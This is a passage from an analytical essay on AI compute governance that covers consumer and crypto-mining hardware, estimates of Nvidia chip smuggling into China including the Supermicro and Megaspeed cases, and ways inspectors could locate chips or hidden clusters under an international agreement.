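The estimate assumes a very determined organizer who has solved the technical problems and makes up for the remaining inefficiency by using more machines. It does not imply that such an effort is likely. Alexander can barely imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many machines, and argues that it could not do so in secret. The plan treats consumer hardware as safe mainly for that reason.

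A rough calculation shows how much inefficiency the figure allows for. If a frontier model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about what outside analysts estimated for the largest training runs of 2025, training it in 100 days would take about 60,000 H100e running at half their rated speed. Five to ten percent of the world's desktop gaming cards have a combined rated speed of 800,000 to 1.6 million H100e, which is 13 to 27 times as much. The discounts for memory, hours and connections in the table above come to a factor of 20, so the plan's estimate looks reasonable for gaming cards.

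The estimate depends heavily on the size of the model. If a frontier run took ten times as much computation, the allowance would shrink to between 1.3 and 2.7, and 5% to 10% of the cards would fall far short. Phones add another uncertainty. GSMA Intelligence's *What Does Elon Musk Think About AI on Smartphones?* acknowledges that the AI circuits in phones and the chips in data centers are good at different tasks, and that few phones have the better circuits. Computing all night would also drain phones' batteries and overheat them. Phones probably contribute much less to the total than their number suggests.

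Because growth in consumer hardware could become a risk, the plan would have governments act if production were heading toward about twice the current level. They would cap the number of consumer chips and let makers trade permits, require chips that can't train AI, or do both. Alexander writes that growth at current rates would reach that point in the mid-2030s. Card speeds suggest a similar date. Nvidia's RTX 5060 from 2025 is about 1.5 times as fast at 8 bits as the RTX 3060 from 2021, and at that pace speed doubles in about seven years. Peddie expects desktop card shipments to fall by 2.5% a year through 2030, so nearly all the growth would have to come from faster cards.

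The world has 60 billion H100e by 2034 in the plan's scenario, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). Gaming cards would then be well under a thousandth of the total, but the plan would still restrict them because inspectors would be watching all other computing power.

Better algorithms could matter sooner than better cards, because they keep lowering the share of the world's computers needed to match today's frontier models. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) warns that an agreement between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, because anyone could hide a few machines.

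### Why Bitcoin machines can't run AI models

Bitcoin miners compete for new coins by testing numbers. A mining machine adds a trial number to a short block of data and scrambles the result twice with a function named SHA-256. If the output is below a target, the miner earns the coins; otherwise, the machine tries another number. SHA-256 always adds whole numbers, shifts their bits and combines them in the same order, so chip designers build these steps directly into the silicon and repeat the circuit many times on each chip.

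Every Bitcoin machine counts as zero H100e because its chips can't run AI models. An AI model needs a chip that multiplies numbers with fractional parts, reads billions of stored values from memory and follows a different program for each model. A Bitcoin chip has no circuits for that kind of multiplication, almost no memory and no way to load a program. It takes in a block of data and outputs a winning trial number, and new software can't change that.

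In 2025 the Bitcoin network passed 10²¹ hashes a second. At about 20 joules per trillion hashes, its mining machines draw roughly 20 gigawatts, about as much as all the AI chips running at the end of that year, including their servers and cooling.

### The graphics cards that Ethereum released

Ethereum's designers wanted people with ordinary graphics cards to be able to mine, so its mining puzzle required repeatedly reading random pieces of a large data file, which had grown to about 5 GB by 2022. Memory speed limited how fast a machine could mine. Graphics cards have fast memory, so purpose-built machines had only a modest advantage over them.

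Just before Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, its network made about 900 trillion trials a second. Matching that speed would have taken 15 million RTX 3070s, at about 60 million trials a second each, or 30 million older AMD RX 580s, at about 30 million each. Most miners had a mixture of old and new models, and some had purpose-built machines, so the number of graphics cards mining Ethereum was probably between 12 and 25 million.

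Older cards were nearly as good at mining as new ones but are almost useless for AI. An RTX 3070 is equivalent to about 0.08 H100e, while an RX 580, which has no matrix circuits, is equivalent to less than 0.01. The network would have freed 1.2 million H100e if every miner had used RTX 3070s, and 200,000 if every miner had used RX 580s. A fair guess is about 600,000, or about 1% of the AI computing power that customers worldwide have bought.

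Some miners switched to other currencies that graphics cards could still mine, such as Ethereum Classic. Those currencies were too small to pay for the electricity of so many cards, and most of those miners left within weeks. Many miners sold their cards secondhand, mainly to gamers, and prices fell. Others rented theirs out through online marketplaces for video rendering or small AI jobs.

Adding the cards that mined Ethereum to the 200 million would count them twice, because Jon Peddie Research already counted them when the manufacturers shipped them. Many of them have probably stopped working after four years or more, much of it under constant load.

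### From mining halls to AI data centers

Mining companies' electricity supply has been much more valuable than their hardware. A new site can take years to get a large grid connection, while a mining company already has the substation, the land and the supply contract. Bitcoin mining also became less profitable in April 2024, when the number of new coins for each solved puzzle halved, as it does about every four years.

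Mining companies turned to leasing out their sites because it brings in more than mining Bitcoin. In late 2025, one megawatt of efficient Bitcoin machines earned roughly $700,000 a year and used about $440,000 of electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, which left less than $300,000 to pay for the machines. Cipher Mining's lease to Amazon was worth $5.5 billion over 15 years for 300 megawatts, or about $1.2 million a year per megawatt, and Amazon supplies the chips.

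The table lists some of the largest agreements that mining companies or the buyers of their sites had signed by the end of 2025. The capacity figures cover only the computers, except Cipher's, which is the figure stated in its lease.

| Host | Site | Main customer | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | Six sites in the US | CoreWeave | 590 |
| Galaxy | Helios, Texas | CoreWeave | 526 |
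| TeraWulf | Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | 360 |
| Cipher Mining | Texas | Amazon | 300 |
| Hut 8 | River Bend, Louisiana | Fluidstack, for Anthropic | 245 |
| IREN | Childress, Texas | Microsoft | 200 |

These add up to about 2.2 gigawatts. Blackwell chips need roughly 0.9 kilowatts per H100e, including their servers, so the six hosts could power about 2.5 million H100e once everything is running. That is about four times the guess for all of Ethereum's graphics cards. Many of the buildings were still under construction when the companies signed.

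Old mining halls are less useful for AI than the power lines that feed them. A Bitcoin machine that loses power for an hour loses only an hour's income, so miners put their machines in cheap sheds with fans and no backup supply. AI customers want liquid cooling, fast fiber connections, batteries and generators. A mining hall costs less than $1 million per megawatt to build, while an AI data center costs around $10 million per megawatt, excluding chips. Core Scientific has converted some of its existing buildings, while TeraWulf has mostly built new ones beside its mine.

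Helios shows how quickly a site can change hands and purpose. Argo Blockchain built it as a Bitcoin mine and sold it to Galaxy, a digital currency firm, for $65 million in December 2022, when mining companies were going bankrupt. By August 2025, CoreWeave had committed to lease all 800 megawatts of the site's approved power, 526 of which would power the computers. CoreWeave itself began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, which mined Ethereum on graphics cards, and moved into cloud computing before Ethereum mining ended.

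Most of the chips at these sites belong to the tenants, so they are already in the totals for CoreWeave, Amazon and others. IREN, however, buys the chips itself and rents them to Microsoft, so its chips fall into Epoch AI's "Other" category even though the customer is a hyperscaler.

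## How many chips have already been diverted unseen?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably moved about 660,000 H100e into China, or roughly 3% of the AI computing power that customers worldwide had bought. That is the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. These export controls are the only large-scale attempt so far to decide where AI chips may go, so the smuggling that evades them is the best available evidence of how many chips a stricter system might lose.

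### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. One method starts from public allegations by prosecutors or journalists about chips diverted in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. About 90% of that computing power comes from two cases, one involving the American server maker Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000 H100e). The other ten cases range from six chips to about 10,000.

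Courts have confirmed few of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips, then subtracts about a fifth for reporting errors. With the middle value of each range, these adjustments reduce the total for known cases from 282,000 to about 150,000 H100e.

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that eventually becomes public. Dividing the 150,000 H100e by Epoch AI's median rate of about 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this method, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

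The 25% detection rate is based on other crimes. According to the figures Epoch AI used, authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than many other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. But nobody has measured the rate for chips, and Epoch AI allows for a range of 10% to 80% (a note in the same study puts the upper end at 60%). The next table repeats the calculation above with different detection rates and different assumptions about what happened at Megaspeed, where about 50,000 chips seem to be missing.

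| Detection rate | No missing Megaspeed chips reached China | Half did | All did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 million H100e | 1.5 million | 2.0 million |
| 25% | 430,000 | 610,000 | 790,000 |
| 60% | 180,000 | 260,000 | 330,000 |
| 80% | 140,000 | 190,000 | 250,000 |

Changing the detection rate alone moves the middle column from 190,000 to 1.5 million, nearly the full range the simulation produced. The Megaspeed case matters less but can still nearly double the result, because each chip added to the known cases raises the total by about three.

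That multiplication is questionable because two cases dominate the list. A detection rate of 25% implies that about 460,000 H100e went unnoticed. Diverting that many would take about seven more operations as large as the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases were on average, or thousands of sellers moving about a hundred chips each. The small sellers could plausibly escape notice, but seven more large operations would be harder to miss.

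### Counting the sellers in China

The other method is to look at sales within China. Selling restricted chips is not illegal there, so sellers advertise and reporters can find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported finding more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and spoke to 11. Some sellers handled dozens of chips a month, while one described a single order for 2,000.

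Based on such reports, Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 sellers were active in 2024 and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle values, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, give a total of about 118,000. Some buyers would have imported chips themselves. Epoch AI guesses that sellers handled 82% of the trade, which raises the 2024 total to about 144,000.

The evidence for 2025 is thinner because fewer articles counted sellers, so the assumed range widens to 20 to 200. Demand also jumped when the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China from April to July. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in those months, and that one reseller sold almost $400 million.

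For both years together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because the calculation multiplies two very uncertain numbers, and sometimes both are large.

Epoch AI combined the two results by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the known cases because indictments contain specific quantities. Even so, the combined median was 660,000, nearer the higher of the two figures. Both distributions have a long upper tail, and averaging draws from them raises the median.

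Averaging also narrows the range, which I think makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Some cases appear in both sets of evidence, and the smuggled servers the Financial Times found on sale may include some from the Supermicro case. Anyone unsure which method is right should allow for anything from about 200,000 to 2 million H100e.

### Why the published estimates differ

The best-known earlier estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper based its case partly on China's long record of smuggling American technology and on how much better Nvidia's restricted chips were than the legal ones. Its median for 2024, the only year it covers, was about 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk added its own estimate for 2025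 to reach a running total of 452,000 H100e, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 103,000 to 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| ChinaTalk, with CNAS for 2024 | Both years | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | Both years | 466,000 | 663,000 |

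All the figures are medians, so the individual years don't add up exactly to the totals. The 2024 estimate from CNAS has two values in H100e because ChinaTalk counted every chip as an H100 or equivalent, while Epoch AI assumed about a third were older A100s.

Most of the gap between the two totals comes from 2025. Epoch AI counts 30% more chips for that year than ChinaTalk does, and its average chip is about 19% more powerful because it assumes a larger share were Blackwells. Epoch AI's mix seems more likely, since the Financial Times described the B200, a Blackwell model, as the most sought-after and most widely available smuggled chip, and the Supermicro indictment also covers B200s.

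The three estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI modeled its count of Chinese sellers on the work at CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from the same CNAS figure. The estimates are also sensitive to single events. News of the Supermicro charges led ChinaTalk to raise its median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. A newly discovered case is a reason to raise the estimate of the total, but it may also mean that investigators catch a larger share than expected, which a model with a fixed detection rate leaves out.

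Forecasts made before the trade grew were far too low. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, published in October 2023, Grunewald and Aird expected smugglers to bring in only hundreds of restricted chips that year. They estimated that a determined effort could bring in 5,500 in 2025 if governments took no new countermeasures, with a 95% range of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 50 times their central figure and above the top of their range.

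### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the indictment dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023. The servers went to a company in Southeast Asia and from there to Chinese customers.

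Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The court will sentence Sun in September 2027, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left Supermicro's board, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Taiwan has also indicted nine people over related exports, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees (Slashdot, 2026, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*).

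Supermicro is not a defendant. It says it dismissed Sun, cut ties with the other two, and is helping the investigation. It also says nobody now in its top management knew about the diversion.

Sun's plea leaves little doubt that the scheme existed, but the number of chips that reached China is still uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May of 2025. If those servers had the same mix of chips as the whole scheme, they would amount to about 29,000 H100e. But the indictment also describes most of the servers ordered by the Southeast Asian company as diverted to China, so Epoch AI counts at least half of the $2.5 billion as having reached China.

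### The Megaspeed case

The evidence about Megaspeed is weaker because it rests on a gap between two counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inspectors cataloged hardware equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or in data centers the inspectors did not visit.

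Nvidia first told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December 2025 it said that it had since visited more warehouses and found missing hardware there, but not how much. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes later Bloomberg reporting that casts doubt on the checks. Nvidia had told Washington that it visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia also undercounted the chips that Megaspeed had bought through server makers by 50,000. It isn't clear whether these are the same 50,000, but checks based on an incomplete list could find every listed chip and still miss others.

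Nvidia also says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newest Blackwells that November, equal to about 44,000 H100e.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), the company says it cooperated with American inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. On December 2, *Megaspeed's $13.3 Billion in Nvidia Deals* (Pritchard, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on company records listing $13.3 billion of deals for Nvidia hardware, almost three times the value of the known imports. These are contracts, not deliveries, and Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026) notes that the records don't show that any hardware reached China.

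No court has ruled on the matter, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so selling them controlled American technology requires a license, which officials will normally refuse. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, did not state in the rule that a diversion occurred. The attorney general has said that prosecutors found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or its chief executive.

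Epoch AI's estimate that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips were diverted still seems right. Later reporting makes Nvidia's reassurances less convincing, but it doesn't show that any of the chips are in China.

### What 2026 adds

Nobody has published a full estimate of smuggling in 2026. If smugglers kept taking 3% of all AI computing power sold, they would have moved about 1.5 million H100e in total by early December. SemiAnalysis' figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China is similar. At 0.9 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100e, depending on how many of the chips are Blackwells, it equals 1.0 to 1.7 million H100e. Chinese companies may have bought some of these chips legally before the rules covered them. ChinaTalk's data puts such purchases at about 220,000 H100e, not counting the H20.

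New cases keep appearing, but they are small by comparison. In early October, American prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, or about 17,000 H100e, assuming the Supermicro mix. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, or about 7,300 chips if each server held eight. In November, the US government counted 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement*.

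Together, the California case and the 917 servers add about a tenth to the 282,000 H100e in known cases. If three quarters of the smuggling up to 2025 had gone unnoticed, we might expect several months of intense attention to have revealed more. This suggests that the detection rate is above 25%, but the evidence is weak because investigations take years and prosecutors keep them secret until they bring charges.

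The rules have changed too, so 2026 may not resemble 2025. In January the US government set conditions for considering licenses to sell some advanced chips to China, which could reduce the incentive to smuggle. In November it began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports.

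### What this record predicts for an international agreement

Some places lost chips at a much higher rate than the 3% average. Most AI chips stayed in the United States, where smugglers had less to gain by starting. Countries other than the United States and China hosted about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. If nearly all of the 660,000 smuggled H100e passed through those countries, about 15% of the computing power sent there went on to China.

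An agreement with serious enforcement should do better against private smugglers than the export controls of 2022 to 2025, which mostly stopped working after a chip's first sale. The US government had no registry of who owned the chips abroad, though Grunewald and Aird had recommended one in 2023, and the enforcement agency's core budget had barely grown since 2018 after inflation. Chinese buyers broke no Chinese law, whereas if China signed the agreement, its own police would presumably be looking for the same chips.

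Detection was also slow. The Supermicro scheme ran for more than two years before anyone was charged. The American inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024, and the company was still importing Nvidia chips in November 2025. The delay matters for a sanctioned project because 10,000 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training in under two weeks. Investigators who find a diversion two years later can punish the people responsible only after the computing has been done.

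The smuggling record is a poor guide to what a government could do. CNAS (2023) judged that independent entrepreneurs were driving the trade more than state-backed networks were, and the later cases mostly involve companies and brokers working for profit, who charged Chinese buyers 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. Even at double the price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $6 billion, which a large state could easily afford. A state with its own chip factories would not need to smuggle, because it could leave some of its output off the declared total. Smuggling data are almost no help in estimating how much it could hide, which depends on tracking and inspection.

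It seems reasonable to guess that private smuggling under an agreement would divert 1% to 3% of the world's AI computing power, though keeping it to 1% would require much better tracking than the United States has had. One percent of today's 50 million H100e is 500,000, enough for fifty clusters of 10,000. The chips would probably be more scattered than that, because smugglers sell much of their stock in small lots. ChinaTalk also doubts how well smuggled chips work in large clusters, since Nvidia won't repair them.

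The chips already in China are a separate problem because they would be missing from American sales records when an agreement began. Chinese authorities may know where many of them are, since the sellers traded openly. If China declared them, they would be registered like any other chips, and comparing its declaration with the estimates above would be an early test of its good faith. But those estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so only a very low declaration would stand out as false.

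## How many chips could be located, and how much could a state hide?

If every major government cooperated, inspectors could probably locate 95% to 99% of the world's AI computing power within about a year. Seven American companies held 78% of it at the end of 2025 and could hand over inventories almost at once. China could declare the chips on its territory, and most other owners are cloud companies that advertise for customers. The main uncertainty is how many smuggled chips inspectors would find. The remaining 1% to 5% would be 500,000 to 2.5 million of the roughly 50 million H100e sold so far.

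A government that wanted to cheat would try to keep some of its own chips in that remainder. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could secretly divert about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power, with an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4%. No government is known to have tried this, so the estimate depends on judgments about how well each method of finding chips would work.

### Sales records and registries

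The easiest way to start locating chips is through sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100e to a named owner, mostly from financial statements and analysts' reports. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify many of the other owners and leave about a million H100e unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster.

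The limit holds only if the named companies still have their chips, because an undisclosed resale would not show up in Epoch AI's figures. Knowing which company holds the chips also does not reveal where they are.

Investigators can use shipping records to trace chips past their first buyer, but they have found few chips this way so far. The records are more useful for identifying middlemen than for counting chips. In September 2026 C4ADS reported on a search of Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that had gone through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would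 have held around 450 chips. Together, the shipments and purchases come to about a thousandth of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved by the end of 2025. Some of the shipments were almost three years old when C4ADS published its report.

Compulsory registration would provide much more information, much faster. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that data center operators report the number and location of their AI chips to a central regulator and update the entry whenever they sell one. They think governments could set this up in less than a year. A registry contains only what owners report, but once registration is compulsory, an inspector who finds an unregistered cluster does not have to show what it was computing to prove an offense.

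The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines mandatory reporting with police work, intelligence gathering and the other methods below. It would then move the chips into monitored facilities, so that inspectors have fewer places to watch. Scher and Thiergart suggest starting these moves early by offering universities and startups tax breaks or help with infrastructure if they house their chips in large data centers.

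### Monitoring the factories

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. Fewer than 20 factories produce advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. The other stages are even more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. An inspector who recorded each chip's serial number at the packaging plant could follow the chip through testing and shipping to its data center.

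*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes ways a chip factory could cheat and an arms control check for each. If a declared factory understated its output, its purchases of silicon wafers and chemicals would be too large for the number of chips it reported. If it brought in undeclared machines, inspectors stationed at the gates could notice the deliveries. Under their 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept such inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for years. A secret factory is the least likely problem for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build one able to make frontier chips without being noticed, because the plants are too large and complex.

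Factory monitoring does not locate chips that customers already have. If sales continued at the recent pace, those chips would still make up 15% of the stock two years after monitoring began. If the agreement stopped production instead, they would remain the entire stock until they wore out.

Monitoring also needs the consent of the country where the factory stands. TSMC's plants are mostly in Taiwan, but the Huawei chips made in China come from factories under Beijing's authority. Scher and colleagues would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Even with better counting, that would require China to agree or the other parties to force it to.

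### Satellite images and electricity

Satellites can find large data centers without anyone's permission. The main clue is cooling, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A site with 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that its computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it would need cooling equipment that in the United States is normally found only on much larger buildings. There, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

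Cooling equipment becomes less useful as a clue as sites get smaller. At 1,000 H100e it looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100e fit in a shipping container. When the researcher Joshua Clymer ran software that identifies data centers on a sample of satellite images, it recognized every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100e for reliable detection rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

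| Site size | Power | Data centers at least this large | What satellite images show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 | Distinctive cooling equipment |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 megawatt | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | Ordinary-looking cooling equipment |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 megawatts | 10,000 to 30,000 | Nothing distinctive |

The counts come from a 2023 study of data centers of every kind, most of which contain no AI chips, so an analyst who finds a large data center still has to learn what is inside it. The first row will also cover more computing power each year because chips are becoming more energy efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that efficiency improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would hold around 25,000 H100e two years from now.

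Satellite images give the earliest warning of a large data center. These sites take about two years or more to go from approval to operation, so analysts can compare new images with old ones and spot a site before its chips arrive.

Electricity records are a second check, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night while most businesses use less after closing time. With a utility's help, inspectors could search its records for steady loads above some size, probably within months. Many of those loads would have nothing to do with AI. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts, and smelters and paper mills also run around the clock. The records also leave out power that a site generates for itself. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes how the Abilene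 campus in Texas was to start on its own gas generators and connect to the grid later, though that site was conspicuous enough to find without electricity records.

### Inspections

Inspectors could start counting declared chips as soon as governments let them in, because the work requires no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure much like existing nuclear inspections. A country lists its data centers and the chips in each, inspectors visit and check a random sample of serial numbers, and cameras at the exits then record any chip that leaves.

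Inspectors could check a list of chips with a small random sample. If 1% of the chips on the list were missing, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If 0.1% were missing, the same chance would require about 3,000 checks. These numbers barely depend on the length of the list, so a country with 2 million chips would need hardly more checks than one with 200,000. However, inspectors would have to reach every chip in the sample, wherever it was.

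Random checks can detect the theft or sale of a declared chip, but not a chip that was never declared, because they sample only from the declared list. Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed had this weakness. A government that wanted to hide computing power would leave it out of its declaration, so routine inspections would be most useful for stopping declared chips from being diverted later. Challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit an undeclared site, can find hidden chips, but only if someone has reason to suspect the site.

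Smugglers have also deceived inspectors after learning of a visit in advance, according to written testimony that Allen, who studies export controls at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gave to a US House committee in 2025. An agreement would therefore have to let inspectors arrive with little warning and choose which machines to examine.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

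People who work on a hidden cluster know about it, however small it is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent layers of verification. The first relies on security features inside the chips, the second on devices that intercept data passing between chips, and the third on sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work.

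The three methods that involve people are the ones Baker and colleagues recommend for every part of verification, including the search for undeclared clusters. They also need the least preparation. The devices and chip features mostly serve to check what known chips are computing, and many do not exist yet. Baker and colleagues count satellite images and public information only as supplements, because these are less robust. They point out that a cheat would pick the weakest part of the system, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it there. If declared chips were closely monitored, the weakest part would be the search for undeclared ones.

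Informants are hard to rely on because a smaller project has fewer people who could report it. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden cluster independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is 87% with 200 people involved, but 18% with 20. The 1% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be far lower in a state that punishes leaks severely. Baker and colleagues also say that the effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

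Staff are also hard to hide from others in their profession. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacture. An agreement could require governments to track where these people work, and inspectors could ask to meet anyone whose whereabouts had become unclear.

### Location checks built into chips

A chip could help prove where it is. In the simplest scheme, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that its maker stored inside it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so a reply that arrives within two thousandths must come from within about 200 kilometers. A chip in Johor, Malaysia, could show that it was near Singapore and not in China. The method gives only a rough location, which suits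 owners who do not want to disclose an address.

If 500 chips from one shipment stop responding to location checks, the authorities know within days that they should visit. By contrast, the people running the Supermicro scheme faced no charges for more than two years. The checks would not reveal a chip that was never enrolled, because nobody would expect it to respond.

The weak point is the secret key, because anyone who extracted it could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 already has such a key, but they doubt it would withstand an attack by a capable government. They expect a new, hardened chip to take at least two years. A separate security device fitted next to existing chips could be quicker, taking one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Inspectors would have to find the chips before they could fit the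 devices.

### Why Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of data centers

Scher and Thiergart want governments to focus on tracking chips from the factory and to search for secret data centers as a supplement. One reason is that a violator using distributed training wouldn't need a large data center. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide one that size.

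They also argue that data centers are the wrong thing to regulate. In 2024 more than 80% of data centers' power went to computing other than AI, and some data centers hold governments' classified networks. Inspectors searching for data centers would have to demand entry to many sensitive sites that have no AI chips. Tracking the chips instead would avoid most of these visits.

They also argue that governments can monitor the chip supply chain, which has few participants, much more easily than every large building in the world. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view by comparing how well factory monitoring and satellites work as the amount of hardware that matters shrinks. Factory monitoring works nearly as well for 1,000 chips as for 100,000, while satellites fail somewhere between those two numbers.

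The argument is convincing for new chips but weaker for chips sold before tracking began, which Scher and Thiergart would look for using methods they consider less reliable. They accept that searching for data centers could be enough if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, or if a government were regulating its own companies rather than a rival state. Customers have bought most of the world's AI computing power since the report came out in November 2024, without the tracking it recommends.

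### Epoch AI's search as a test

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers project is the best public test of how much outsiders can find. Its researchers look for large AI sites in news reports and company announcements, then confirm the details with building permits and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites found this way contained 15% of the 20.2 million H100e, or about 3 million. That is 19% of the roughly 16 million that were running at the time.

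Epoch AI looked for the largest sites and did not try to list every one, so the 15% is not a detection rate. A missing site may be one the researchers did not investigate. They had no spies and no power to demand information, but the owners were not hiding these sites, and many had announced them to impress investors.

The project shows how much locating chips depends on their owners' cooperation. Public sources linked 78% of the world's AI computing power to a company but only 15% to a particular place. Most of the difference is chips in the ordinary data centers of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and a government could demand their locations from the companies.

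### American law in December 2026

The United States does not require companies to register AI chips. An October 2023 executive order required them to report the location of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

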